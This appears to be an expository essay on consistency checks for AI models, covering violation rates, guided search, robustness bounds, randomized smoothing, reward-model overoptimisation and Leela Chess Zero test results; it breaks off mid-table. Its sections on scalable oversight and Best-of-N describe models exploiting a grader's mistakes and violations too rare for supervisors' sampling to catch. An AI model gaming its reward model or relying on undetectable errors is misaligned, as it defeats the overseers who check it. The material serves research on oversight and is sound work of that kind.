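# How often AI models contradict themselves, and whether a search can still make them: violation rates and worst cases as models improve

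## Consistency checks and the two ways to test them

A consistency check tests an AI model by comparing its answers to related questions with one another, rather than with a known truth. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) illustrates the idea with football. A team must survive the group stage of the World Cup to win it, so a forecasting model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 tournament must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. In 2023 nobody could tell whether 50% was a good forecast, but if the model had put survival at 40%, even someone who knew nothing about football could have seen a mistake.

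The general form of such a rule goes as follows. Take inputs x₁, …, xₙ whose correct answers y₁, …, yₙ exist, though nobody knows them. Find a relation P between inputs and a relation Q between answers, both simple enough for a person to verify, such that whenever P holds of the inputs, Q must hold of the correct answers. A model f, which returns the answer f(x) to the input x, is consistent with the rule if, for all inputs,

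P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

In the football case, P is "the event in x₁ can happen only if the event in x₂ happens", and Q is "the first probability is no larger than the second".

A *violation* is a set of inputs that satisfies P while the model's answers fail Q. A violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, because the correct answers y₁, …, yₙ would satisfy Q. It doesn't show which one. If the model gives 50% for winning and 40% for surviving, the first number may be too high, the second may be too low, or both may be wrong.

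Passing a check proves much less. A model that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question is a useless forecaster, but it satisfies both the World Cup rule and the rule that the chances of an event and of its opposite must add up to 100%.

Fluri and colleagues mostly use rules that hold without exception, so every violation is a real error. For instance, forecasts of the men's 100-metre world record must not get slower in later years. Similarly, if White and Black swap places in a chess position, with the board mirrored and the turn passed to the other colour, the player to move must have the same chances as before. Paraphrases are a less reliable test because two wordings can describe slightly different events. The team checked its paraphrases by hand but says it may have missed some bad ones.

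### Metamorphic testing

The method comes from software engineering. Testers normally need an oracle, a way of knowing the right output. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) addressed programs that have none. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. Confirming that a route is the shortest is about as hard as finding it. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest route back has the same length as the shortest route out, so the tester can run the program in both directions and knows there is a bug if the lengths differ.

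They also argued that a test a program passes can still lead the tester to a bug. Their example is a program that looks up numbers in a sorted list. Given the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and asked for 25, it correctly returns position 6. The tester then asks for the two neighbours, 18 and 40, which must be at positions 5 and 7. The program reports both as missing, because it skips an entry each time it moves to the upper part of the list.

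The technique suits machine learning well because inputs are often plentiful and labels expensive. Wayne, in an essay also titled *Metamorphic Testing*, gives the example of a speech-to-text system. Doubling the volume of a recording or adding traffic noise should not change the transcript, and this can be checked without anyone listening to the recording. Fluri and colleagues describe their checks as metamorphic testing applied where humans can't know the right answer, not just where it is expensive to obtain.

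### Violation rates, violation existence and search

Answers that should agree rarely agree exactly. Language models tend to state probabilities in multiples of 5%, for example, so rounding alone can create a gap of up to 0.05. Testers therefore count a disagreement as a violation only if it reaches a chosen size, called the *severity threshold*. A violation rate means little unless the reader knows this threshold. Fluri and colleagues set it at 0.2 for probability forecasts. For chess, they report thresholds from 0.05 to 1.0 on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). On one of their chess checks, raising the threshold from 0.05 to 1.0 reduces the share of violations from about a fifth to under one in ten thousand. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which had six language models evaluate chess positions, used a threshold of 300 centipawns, the value of three pawns.

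The *violation rate* is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which the model breaks the check, so it depends on which inputs are drawn. *Violation existence* is whether any permitted input, however rare, breaks the check. Suppose a forecaster faces 1,000 pairs of questions, each asking whether a team will win a tournament and whether it will survive the first round. Twenty of the pairs concern handball, and the model breaks the check on ten of those and on no others. A tester who draws evenly from all 1,000 pairs measures a violation rate of 1%. One who draws only from handball measures 50%, and one who draws only from the other sports measures zero. The same model produces all three rates, and violations exist as long as handball questions are permitted.

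Something similar happens with real models. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) examined models that generate chess games move by move, and attacked them with move sequences meant to draw out illegal moves. Models trained on large curated collections of games seemed surprisingly sound when the attack started from a familiar opening. When the attacks started from 1,000 random but legal openings absent from the training data, at lengths of 10, 20 and 30 moves per player, they succeeded significantly more often, and increasingly so as the starting position became less familiar. This success rate depends on the starting distribution in the same way as the violation rate described above, though the two rates measure different things.

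Whether a violation exists also depends on which inputs the tester chooses to permit. A *reachable input* is one that an opponent or user can bring about when the model is in use. A tester can also write many inputs that are unreachable. A violation on one of these still proves an error, but it is a much weaker reason to worry about deployment.

Testers can look for violations in two ways. *Random sampling* chooses inputs without regard to how the model answers, and it gives an estimate of the violation rate. *Guided search* uses the model's earlier answers or its internal workings to choose what to test next. For example, a tester might keep the chess positions on which the engine's answers conflicted most, alter them slightly and test again, which is roughly what the 2023 team did with a genetic algorithm. Because guided search deliberately looks for violations, it can't estimate their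 rate, but it can show that they exist and measure the *search effort*, meaning the number of queries or amount of computation it took to find one.

A search can prove that a model violates a consistency check by finding one example, but finding none may only mean that the search was poor. Fluri and colleagues warn against treating an empty result as proof that a model has no bugs. Proving that a model is consistent is computationally hard for most properties of interest.

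### How game engines search, and what visits are

Much of the evidence comes from chess and Go, partly because a tester can make a game engine stronger by changing a single setting.

Modern engines such as Leela Chess Zero (chess) and KataGo (Go) follow the design of AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. A neural network takes in a position and returns a policy and a value. The policy is a probability for each legal move, a first guess at what a strong player would do. The value is a single number for the expected result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The engine uses the network to steer a search through possible continuations, rather than simply playing the move with the highest policy probability.

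Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, written by Leela's developers, sets out the loop. The engine keeps a tree of positions with the current one at the root. It walks down the tree until it arrives at a position it has not yet evaluated. It runs the network on that position, and then passes the resulting value back up the path, updating the average at each position along the way. One such pass is a *visit*. (Papers also speak of nodes, playouts or simulations, which differ in small ways that matter little here.) On the way down the engine always follows the move with the highest score

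Q + c · P · √N_total / (1 + N),

where Q is the average value found so far beyond that move, P is the network's policy probability for it, N is the number of visits the move has had, N_total is the number of visits to the position it starts from, and c is a constant. (This P has nothing to do with the relation P above.)

For example, suppose c is 1 and a position has had 100 visits. Move A has a policy probability of 0.8, 90 visits and an average value of 0.10. Move B has a policy probability of 0.2, 9 visits and an average value of 0.30. A scores 0.10 + 0.8 × 10/91, or about 0.19, and B scores 0.30 + 0.2 × 10/10 = 0.50. The next visit therefore goes to B, even though the network gave A a higher probability. If B keeps its high average, it will overtake A in visits. When the visits run out, the engine plays the move that has received the most. With only one visit, there is no look-ahead,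 and the engine plays the move with the highest policy probability.

This makes the search very selective. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional engine, and lost none of their 100 games.

More visits make an engine stronger without any change to the network. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) varied only the search used with networks trained for the board game Hex, from 1 node to 512, and playing strength rose along an S-shaped curve. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) found that the Elo rating of the Go engine KataGo grows roughly with the logarithm of its visits. The gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often each wins. They estimate that the strongest KataGo network of the time rated about 2,740 with no search, the level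 of a weak professional. With 8 playouts it reached about 3,060, within the world's top 500, and beyond 128 it was superhuman. At 512 it rated near 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the best human player at the time. These estimates chain together several comparisons between programs, so the exact figures are less reliable than the trend.

This is about as clean an experiment as the field offers, since successive language models differ in size, data and training all at once. But extra visits correct the network's mistakes by searching further ahead and leave the network unchanged, so a result about visits may not carry over to models that improve through training. Jones did find that training and search can substitute for each other in playing strength, with ten times more computation in training reducing the computation needed in search by a factor of about fifteen. More search also doesn't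 help in every position. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) cites an earlier comparison of Leela with perfect endgame play, in which deeper search helped overall, but in some positions the network alone chose the right move and a small search switched to a wrong one.

### Randomness in language models

Testers can run a game engine so that the same position gets practically the same evaluation every time. This is harder with language models because they produce text by sampling from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) separates this deliberate randomness from randomness in the computing system, which persists even at temperature zero. Willison (2025) quotes one explanation, that the number of requests a server processes together varies with its load, and that this variation is enough to alter the output. Some models,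 including GPT-5, don't let users set the temperature, so *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran the same task on GPT-5 three times and found a success rate close to 96% each time.

A model might therefore answer 50% and then 40% to the same question. A tester can measure how much inconsistency comes from this randomness by repeating one wording and seeing how far the answers spread. In Fluri and colleagues' tests of GPT-3.5-turbo, four phrasings of a question produced a gap above 0.2 in about 30% of tests, compared with 6% for four word-for-word repeats, so chance alone explains less than a fifth of the severe disagreements. In their main experiments, they also asked each question three or six times and took the median answer. They add that random contradictions should still count against a model in high-stakes uses. That seems right to me as a standard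 for deployment, but it does not help find the cause.

### The 2023 expectation, and why it matters for supervision

Fluri and colleagues write that as models grow stronger, violations may become so rare that only guided search can find them, and that it is unclear whether even guided search will find the important ones efficiently. In 2023 this was a conjecture, based mainly on evidence from a chess engine and a classifier of legal cases. It could be wrong if violations disappear altogether as models improve, or if they persist but take too much computation to find. In the same year, Wang and colleagues asked a closely related question, whether gains in average performance also bring robustness in the worst case.

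The answer matters for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising models whose answers people cannot check. A supervisor who cannot grade a forecast or a chess evaluation can still notice when two of them contradict each other. But if the violation rate falls far enough, random sampling will find no violations, and the supervisor can no longer tell a model with no violations from one whose violations the samples missed.

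How much that matters depends on who chooses the inputs. If they come from ordinary users who aren't trying to make the model fail, and the test inputs resemble theirs, the violation rate is close to the number the supervisor needs. But an opponent in a game chooses inputs in order to win. Similarly, a model graded by a second model during training may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes, because training rewards any answer that earns a high grade. Both the opponent and the training process are already carrying out a guided search, so the supervisor needs to know how much effort such a search takes to find a violation.

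## What a low violation rate implies about the worst case, in mathematics

If a model breaks a check on a share e of N equally likely inputs, there are eN violations. Because violations come in whole numbers, a rate below 1/N means there are none. Zero violations is a realistic goal for a small set of inputs, because a tester can run all of them. But Go has about 10^172 possible states, by an estimate that Wang and colleagues cite. A model that failed on one state in a trillion (e = 10^-12) would fail on about 10^160 of them, and a tester could not practically draw enough random samples to distinguish it from a perfect model.

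In a domain of that size, a tester can be confident that there are no violations only if the system's structure rules them out. For example, an engine that turns every board to one standard orientation before evaluating it can't break the rule that rotated copies of a board must get the same evaluation.

### How many random tests it takes

If a model's violation rate is e, the chance that n independent random tests find at least one violation is 1 − (1 − e)^n. Fluri and colleagues used 400,000 positions for most of their chess checks. With that many tests and a violation rate of one in a million, the chance is about 33%, so about two out of three such studies would miss the violations entirely. A 95% chance requires about three million positions.

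The same formula shows how little an empty result proves. If n tests find nothing, the tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/n. When Fluri and colleagues swapped the colours in 400,000 chess positions, the engine's evaluation never shifted by more than 0.75 on the scale from −1 to 1. That is compatible with a rate of zero for violations of this size, and also with a rate of seven in a million. (The formula assumes that every test has the same chance of failure. It fits repeated attempts on one prompt badly, because prompts differ in how easily they fail.)

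A sample of size n gives almost no information about probabilities below 1/n. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of 10^-10 and 10^-20, which no feasible random sample can distinguish because both produce only zeros. Such differences can matter a great deal in use, since a failure with probability 10^-6 will happen about a thousand times in a billion queries, even if nobody is trying to cause it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives this as one reason to measure probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-9, where plain sampling is no longer feasible.

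Testers usually measure such a small probability as a product of larger ones. Suppose a failure has probability 10^-6, and some score rises as inputs get closer to it. The tester draws 1,000 inputs, notes the score that the top tenth exceed, draws 1,000 new inputs that all exceed that score, and repeats. With a pass rate of one in ten, the tester reaches the failure after six rounds, and the product of the six pass rates is 10^-6. If drawing the new inputs takes little compute, about 6,000 runs of the model can replace several million. The 2026 paper uses a version of this method that sets the score levels during the search.

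*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to text. The method samples only from the original language model, but periodically shifts more of its sampling to unfinished outputs that look more likely to end in the failure, judging by the model's internal representations. On safety-related tasks, it estimated rare probabilities more efficiently and reliably than direct sampling.

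Unlike an ordinary guided search, these methods can also estimate a rate, because they track how strongly they favoured each input. But guidance can fail. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reports that an older method that searches over input tokens often finds no input that triggers the rarest failures, and then wrongly estimates their probability as zero.

### What a search can exploit

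A violation rate does not depend on where the violations are or on what surrounds them. The effort of a search depends on both.

Suppose a model takes inputs with 20 yes-or-no features and fails a consistency check only when all 20 have particular values. If each feature is equally likely to be yes or no, the violation rate is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million, and random sampling needs about a million queries on average to find a violation. If the model's answers disagree a little more with each feature that has the right value, a search can start from any input, flip the features one at a time, keep each flip that increases the disagreement, and reach the violation within 21 queries. If the answers instead agree perfectly until all 20 features are right, the violation rate is the same, but a search that sees only the answers can do no better than try the combinations one by one.

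Clustering also affects how many queries a search needs. Consider two game engines that each misjudge one position in a million. One engine's errors are scattered randomly, so finding one doesn't help to find the next, and each further violation takes about another million queries. The other engine fails on exactly the positions that contain a certain rare formation of pieces. Without a helpful score, its first violation may take just as many queries to find. But once a tester works out the formation, they can produce as many violations as they want, at about one query each.

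This difference matters even more to an opponent than to a tester. Against the engine with the formation, an opponent can learn to steer games towards that formation, whatever the engine does along the way. The cyclic weakness in Go engines, described in a later section, is an example. An opponent can also find scattered errors. With 30 possible moves each turn and the ability to predict the engine's replies, the opponent can choose among 30^5, or about 24 million, positions after five turns, and about 24 of these would be violations. Finding one would take about a million queries, though, and one misjudged position need not lose the engine the game. The discovery also stops being useful once the engine varies its replies.

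Wang and colleagues argue that KataGo must have weak spots, because perfect play is intractable in a game as complex as Go, but that they could be quite hard to find. KataGo learns by playing against itself, which tends to expose easily discovered exploits so that training removes them. An engine's violation rate on positions from its own games may therefore be low partly because training has already corrected the weaknesses that occur there. The rate would then be a poor guide to positions that self-play seldom visits.

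Some violations are useless to an opponent because they cannot be reached in play. Wang and colleagues discuss an attack by Lan and co-authors, who made KataGo play poorly when it had fewer than 50 visits by adding two carefully chosen moves to a Go board. The move history on such a board implies that KataGo had just chosen a seemingly poor move, and an attacker who could force it to do that could also force it to resign.

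*Search gain* is the number of violations a guided search finds divided by the number random sampling finds with the same number of queries. If 10,000 random queries find 5 violations and 10,000 guided queries find 40, the search gain is 8. If errors are scattered at random, the search gain is about 1.

The gain can't exceed 1/e, because at best every guided query finds a violation. The limit is therefore 5 for a model with a violation rate of 20%, and a million for a model with a rate of one in a million. This makes gains hard to compare between models. A stronger model can show a larger gain than a weaker one even though the search finds fewer violations in it, because the rate under random sampling has fallen by a larger factor. If random sampling finds no violations, a tester can't calculate the gain and can only say that it is probably large.

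### How close the nearest error must be

The rate does not determine how hard an error is to find, but under some conditions it limits how far away the nearest one can be. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, studied image classifiers under Gaussian noise, which shifts every pixel value by an independent random amount of typical size s. Let m be the probability that the classifier gets a noisy copy of an image wrong. If m is below one half, then the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most

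−s · Φ⁻¹(m).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(m) is negative when m is below one half. Distance is the straight-line distance between two images, treated as lists of pixel values. The result holds for any classifier.

It follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) credits to Sudakov and Tsirelson in 1974. The inequality concerns enlarging a set of images by adding every image within some distance of it. Among all sets that the noise hits with probability m, a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, gains the least probability. The boundary of this half-space is at distance −s·Φ⁻¹(m) from the original image. Enlarging the half-space by that distance moves its boundary to the original image, so it then contains half of the noisy copies.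 Any other set of errors with probability m, whatever its shape, therefore contains at least half after the same enlargement.

With an error rate of 1%, half of the noisy copies are within 2.33s of an error. With a rate of one in a million, half are within 4.75s. So a 10,000-fold reduction in the rate only about doubles the distance within which an error must exist. These distances are upper limits, and the errors may be much closer.

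These distances are small because images have many dimensions. Noise typically moves an image with n pixel values by about s√n. The small colour images in CIFAR-10 have 3,072 values, so noise with s = 0.1 moves them by about 5.5. With a 1% error rate, the bound puts the nearest error within 0.23, more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy copy. With an error rate of one in a million, the distance is 0.48, more than 11 times closer. In three dimensions, the same noise would typically move a point by only about 0.17, so an error at 0.23 would not be surprising.

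Ford and colleagues tested how real networks compare with the bound. For five image classifiers, they took 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, searched for a nearby error from each copy, and found median distances already close to the largest the bound allows. They also measured distances from clean images. The theorem does not cover these, but they could be calculated exactly if the errors formed a half-space. One classifier labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle". If those errors formed a half-space, the nearest one would be at a distance of 0.246 from the clean picture. The search found a poodle error at 0.189 and an error with a different label at only 0.024.

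Adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from images chosen to fool it, pushed errors further away on CIFAR-10, mainly by reducing the error rate in noise. The inequality requires this for any classifier already close to the bound. This is evidence that average and worst-case performance can improve together. But reducing the error rate in noise to zero is hard. Another CIFAR-10 classifier, trained on noisy images, reached 99.9% accuracy on its training set but only 77.5% on new images with the same noise.

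The bound concerns only whether a nearby error exists, not how hard it is to find. Among error sets with the same rate, the half-space is the furthest from a typical input, but it is also about the easiest to find, because a search can move straight toward the boundary. Scattered errors are closer and much harder to find.

### Boards and text

Chess positions and text are discrete, so they can't be shifted by a small random amount. The natural distance between two boards or two texts is the number of places where they differ, called the Hamming distance, and versions of the theorem exist for it.

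*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) considers strings of n random bits. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of them, then for large n, at least half of all strings are within about 1.17√n bit changes of an error. A changed string counts as an error only if the classifier is wrong about that string itself. This definition matters for boards, because moving a piece usually changes the correct evaluation.

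Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extend the idea to strings whose places can take any values, as long as each place is drawn independently. That includes a Go board on which every point is empty, black or white. If a set of such strings has probability m, then the strings within b changes of it have probability at least

1 − exp(−b²/n) / m.

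Their argument works for any undesired event, not only misclassification, so the set can be the positions on which an engine breaks a consistency check. Setting the expression to one half gives b = √(n · ln(2/m)). The table shows the distance within which at least half of all inputs have an error, according to each of the three results.

| Error rate | Image with noise of size s | String of 10,000 random bits | Go board with 361 independent points |
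|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33s | 117 bits | 44 points |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72s | 186 bits | 60 points |
| 1 in a million | 4.75s | 238 bits | 73 points |
| 1 in a trillion | 7.03s | 352 bits | 102 points |

In every column, the distance grows far more slowly than the rate falls. But the guarantee is weak for actual boards. Seventy-three points are a fifth of a Go board, and a position changed that much has little to do with the original. For a chessboard's 64 squares and a rate of one in a million, the formula gives 31 changes, which is close to no guarantee. The guarantee is stronger for longer inputs, because √n grows more slowly than n. For a text of 100,000 words, about 1,200 changes would be enough, or 1.2% of the words.

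The more serious problem is the assumption of independence. The words in a text depend on one another, and so do the stones on a Go board. *Classifying the Concentration of the Boolean Cube for Dependent Distributions* (2024) notes that the geometric property behind these results can fail when a distribution separates into distant clumps. For example, suppose that half of a model's inputs are legal contracts and half are records of chess games, and that it errs on 2% of the game records and never on a contract. Its error rate is 1%, but no contract is a few word changes away from an error. Diochnos and colleagues say that results of this kind do not yet cover distributions that generate images, voices or other data of practical interest. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) still describes the geometric property as an assumption about the inputs, one that a key earlier theorem on robustness needs.

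Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, prove a result that fits games and conversations better because it doesn't require the steps to be independent. They consider a random process of n steps in which each step may depend on everything before it, as a word depends on the preceding text. An attacker watches the process and may override some steps, and the process then continues from the altered history. If the process would end in a violation with probability m when left alone, an attacker can raise that probability to 1 − δ by overriding a number of steps proportional to √(n · ln(1/(mδ))).

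This result is still not a theorem about opponents, because the attacker may override any step, while an opponent in a game controls only its own moves. The constant of proportionality also matters. For a game of 200 moves, a violation probability of one in a million and δ of one half, the square root is about 54 before multiplying by that constant.

### Finding the nearby error

Etesami and colleagues also show that an attacker can find these errors. Their algorithm goes through the input one place at a time and makes a change if it sufficiently raises the chance that a random completion of the rest ends in an error. The algorithm needs a way to tell whether a given input is an error, which a consistency check can provide.

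The running time is at most polynomial in n, 1/m and 1/δ, so this search takes longer when the rate is lower. To notice that an event of probability one in a million has become twice as likely, the algorithm needs millions of random completions. The theorem rules out a running time that grows exponentially with the length of the input, as long as the rate isn't exponentially small, but the search can still be slow at very low rates.

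Another of their theorems shows why guiding the search matters. Suppose errors make up half of all bit strings. A tester receives a random string, lists nearby strings before testing any of them, and then tests them all. For some arrangements of the errors, no list of reasonable length is appreciably more likely to contain an error than the original string is to be one.

In the proof, the errors form a half-space facing in a random direction. Bit flips chosen without knowing the direction mostly cancel out and hardly move the string towards the boundary. Testing nearby strings one after another and adapting to the results doesn't help, because almost all of them give the same result, so the tester learns nothing about which flips help. An efficient search for an error close to the original string has to test strings far from it. So if a tester makes a few random changes to a chess position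 or a prompt and finds no violation, that is weak evidence that there is none nearby, even if violations are common overall.

### Randomized smoothing

An average over noise can also provide a guarantee against the worst case. In randomized smoothing, the user doesn't ask the original classifier f about an input x directly. The user adds Gaussian noise of size σ to x many times, runs f on every noisy copy, and takes the most common answer. This majority vote defines a new classifier, g. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that if f gives the winning answer with probability at least p_A, and every other answer with probability at most p_B, then g gives the same answer for every input within a distance of

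R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With only two possible answers, the guaranteed radius simplifies to σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). If 99% of the noisy copies agree, no change to the input smaller than 2.33σ can change the majority answer. If all but one in a million agree, the radius is 4.75σ.

These are the same numbers as in the isoperimetric bound, because the half-space is again the extreme case. Suppose an attacker shifts x by a distance d. Among all classifiers that give the winning answer on a share p_A of the noisy copies, that share falls most for the one with a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. It falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). Every other classifier therefore also keeps its majority up to that distance. Cohen and colleagues show that these probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger distance.

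The guarantee has several limits:

- It covers g and not f. The original classifier may still have errors very close to x.
- It ensures that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct.
- The user can only estimate p_A by sampling. Even if f gives the same answer everywhere, certifying a radius of 4σ with 99.9% confidence takes on the order of 100,000 noisy copies. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, certifying one image took 110 seconds.
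- More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, the best setting for a radius of 0.5 gave an accuracy of 67%, and 49% of test images had an answer that was both correct and certified. For a radius of 3, these figures fell to 44% and 12%. (A radius of 1 is enough to change a thousand pixel values by 8 each, on a scale of 0 to 255.)

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that Gaussian noise has no direct meaning for text, because a model reads words from a fixed vocabulary. *CluCERT* (2025) therefore masks random words, replaces them with words of similar meaning, and takes the most common answer over many such variants. According to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), randomized smoothing is hard to use on large models because it applies to choosing a label, not to generating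 text, and because it needs an impractical tens to hundreds of thousands of runs per input. That paper studies how the guarantee changes with fewer runs, but only for changes to the image, not to the accompanying text.

For consistency checks, smoothing seems most useful against paraphrases that differ in a few words. It is less suited to many other rules. Swapping the colours in a chess position changes every occupied square, so the new position is far outside any certified radius. The chances of winning a tournament and of surviving its group stage are allowed to differ, so a guarantee that answers stay constant near each question does not ensure that the first chance is no higher than the second.

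### Optimising against a model that is right on average

The grading models mentioned earlier, whose mistakes training can exploit, are called reward models. A policy is the rule by which a model chooses its responses. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and co-authors, 2024) proves that a low average error in a reward model does not ensure that optimising a policy against it will produce a good policy.

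*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves a quantitative result of this kind for Best-of-N, one of the simplest forms of optimisation. In Best-of-N, a language model writes N responses to a prompt, and the user keeps the one that the reward model grades highest.

Suppose a reward model grades perfectly except on one response in 10,000. Those responses are worthless, with a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives them the top grade of 1, higher than any other response. Its mean squared error is 0.0001. A user who takes a single response gets a bad one 0.01% of the time, but a user who takes the highest-graded of N responses gets a bad one whenever the sample contains any, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^N. This is about 10% for N = 1,000 and 63% for N = 10,000. The same formula gives the chance of detecting a violation with N random tests,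 but here the user receives the bad response when the search finds one.

Huang and colleagues measure the harm as regret, the shortfall in true reward compared with a good policy. They show that, for any N above some minimum, there are cases where the regret of Best-of-N is at least about √(N·ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on responses from the original language model. For example, if a reward model overrates 1% of responses by 0.1 and scores the rest correctly, ε² is 0.0001. With N = 100, the expression equals 0.1, the same as the error on each overrated response, and a sample of 100 responses contains at least one of these 63% of the time.

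Larger samples are also more likely to contain a good response, so quality can first rise with N and then fall. Huang and colleagues found this pattern on a set of grade-school math problems. As N grew, the reward model's grades kept rising, while the share of correct answers rose at first and then declined.

A cleverer way of choosing responses can't remove the problem completely. For any method that works from this reward model and samples from the original language model, they prove that there are cases with a regret of at least

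¼ · √(C · ε²),

where C measures how far the good policy departs from the original language model. If the good policy picks evenly from the best 1% of the model's responses, C is 100. With ε² = 0.0001, the unavoidable regret is then 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1.

But a low average error does help if C stays fixed, because cutting the mean squared error by a factor of 10,000 then cuts the bound by a factor of 100. Huang and colleagues give an algorithm that matches the bound up to a constant factor. It penalises response distributions that differ too much from the original model's, and once the penalty is set, the algorithm's guarantee does not weaken as N grows. A reward model with a low average error can therefore be safe to optimise against if the optimisation stays close to the responses used to measure that error.

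*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for training. Its bound on regret depends on how accurate the reward is on the responses used to calibrate it, and on how well those responses cover what the trained model will produce. The coverage term can grow without limit if the trained model often gives responses that were very rare in the calibration set. The paper proposes choosing calibration responses that cover what the model might produce after training. By the same reasoning, a violation rate is more informative about a model under optimisation pressure if the tester includes inputs that the optimiser produces as well as inputs from ordinary use.

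## Random-sampling tests of chess engines

The largest set of violation rates for a superhuman system comes from chess. Fluri and colleagues ran four checks on Leela Chess Zero, comparing its evaluations of related positions on the scale from −1 to 1:

- Forced moves. If a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change the expected result, so the evaluation should stay the same.
- Recommended moves. The evaluation should also stay the same after the move that the engine itself rates best, because it already assumes best play.
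- Position mirroring. Swapping the colours, as described earlier, should change nothing for the player to move.
- Board transformations. Without pawns or castling rights, the orientation of the board doesn't matter, so every rotation and reflection should get the same evaluation.

For the first three checks, they took 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games. Pawnless boards are rare in such games, so for the fourth they generated 200,000 at random, giving both sides the same four pieces. They recorded the largest change in evaluation across seven rotated or reflected copies of each board, so this check had more chances to fail than the others. Leela used 400 visits per position. The table shows how often the evaluations differed by more than each threshold.

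| Check | Above 0.05 | Above 0.1 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

In about 120 of the 400,000 positions (0.03%), Leela's evaluation changed by more than 0.5 after its own recommended move. A change of 0.5 equals 25 percentage points in the chance of winning if the chance of a draw stays the same. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move that allowed White to force mate. After the move, Leela put Black's chance at 0%.

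Small gaps in the recommended-move check can be legitimate, because the result becomes more certain as a game goes on. Fluri and colleagues estimate this effect at around 1/N, where N is the number of half-moves left. With 50 half-moves left, it is about 0.02, which could raise the figures in the first column of the table but hardly those in the others.

Leela did far better on position mirroring than on rotations and reflections. This is likely because AlphaZero-type engines turn the board to face the player to move before the network evaluates it, so the network receives almost the same input for a position and its mirror image. The engine makes no similar adjustment when a tester rotates the board by 90 degrees.

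### How the rate falls with more visits

Fluri and colleagues then repeated the recommended-move check with the same network and between 1 and 3,200 visits.

| Visits | Above 0.05 | Above 0.1 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 32.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% | 0.07% | 0.03% |
| 200 | 26.8% | 4.7% | 0.3% | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
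| 800 | 12.8% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.02% | under 0.01% |
| 1,600 | 10.5% | 1.0% | 0.06% | under 0.01% | 0% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Violations became milder as well as rarer. With one visit, about one in five of the differences above 0.05 was also above 0.25, compared with about one in 200 with 3,200 visits.

A chess player who commented on the team's post about the paper doubted that Leela was superhuman with so few visits. A coauthor cited a rough estimate of 3,000 Elo at 100 visits and 3,300 at 1,000, above any human rating, and the commenter largely withdrew the objection. The exchange does not establish that Leela is superhuman in the single-visit row, because both treated that setting as weaker.

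With larger numbers of visits, the logarithm of the violation rate falls almost in a straight line as the logarithm of the visits rises. This is a power law,

rate = A · v^(−k),

where v is the number of visits and A and k are constants. Going from 400 to 3,200 visits multiplies v by 8, so k is the logarithm of the reduction in the rate divided by the logarithm of 8. To cut the rate by a further factor of 100, the engine would need 100^(1/k) times as many visits. The next table works this out, starting from 3,200 visits.

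| Severity threshold | Reduction from 400 to 3,200 visits | k | Extra visits for a hundredfold cut | Total visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.0 times | 0.53 | about 6,100 times | about 20 million |
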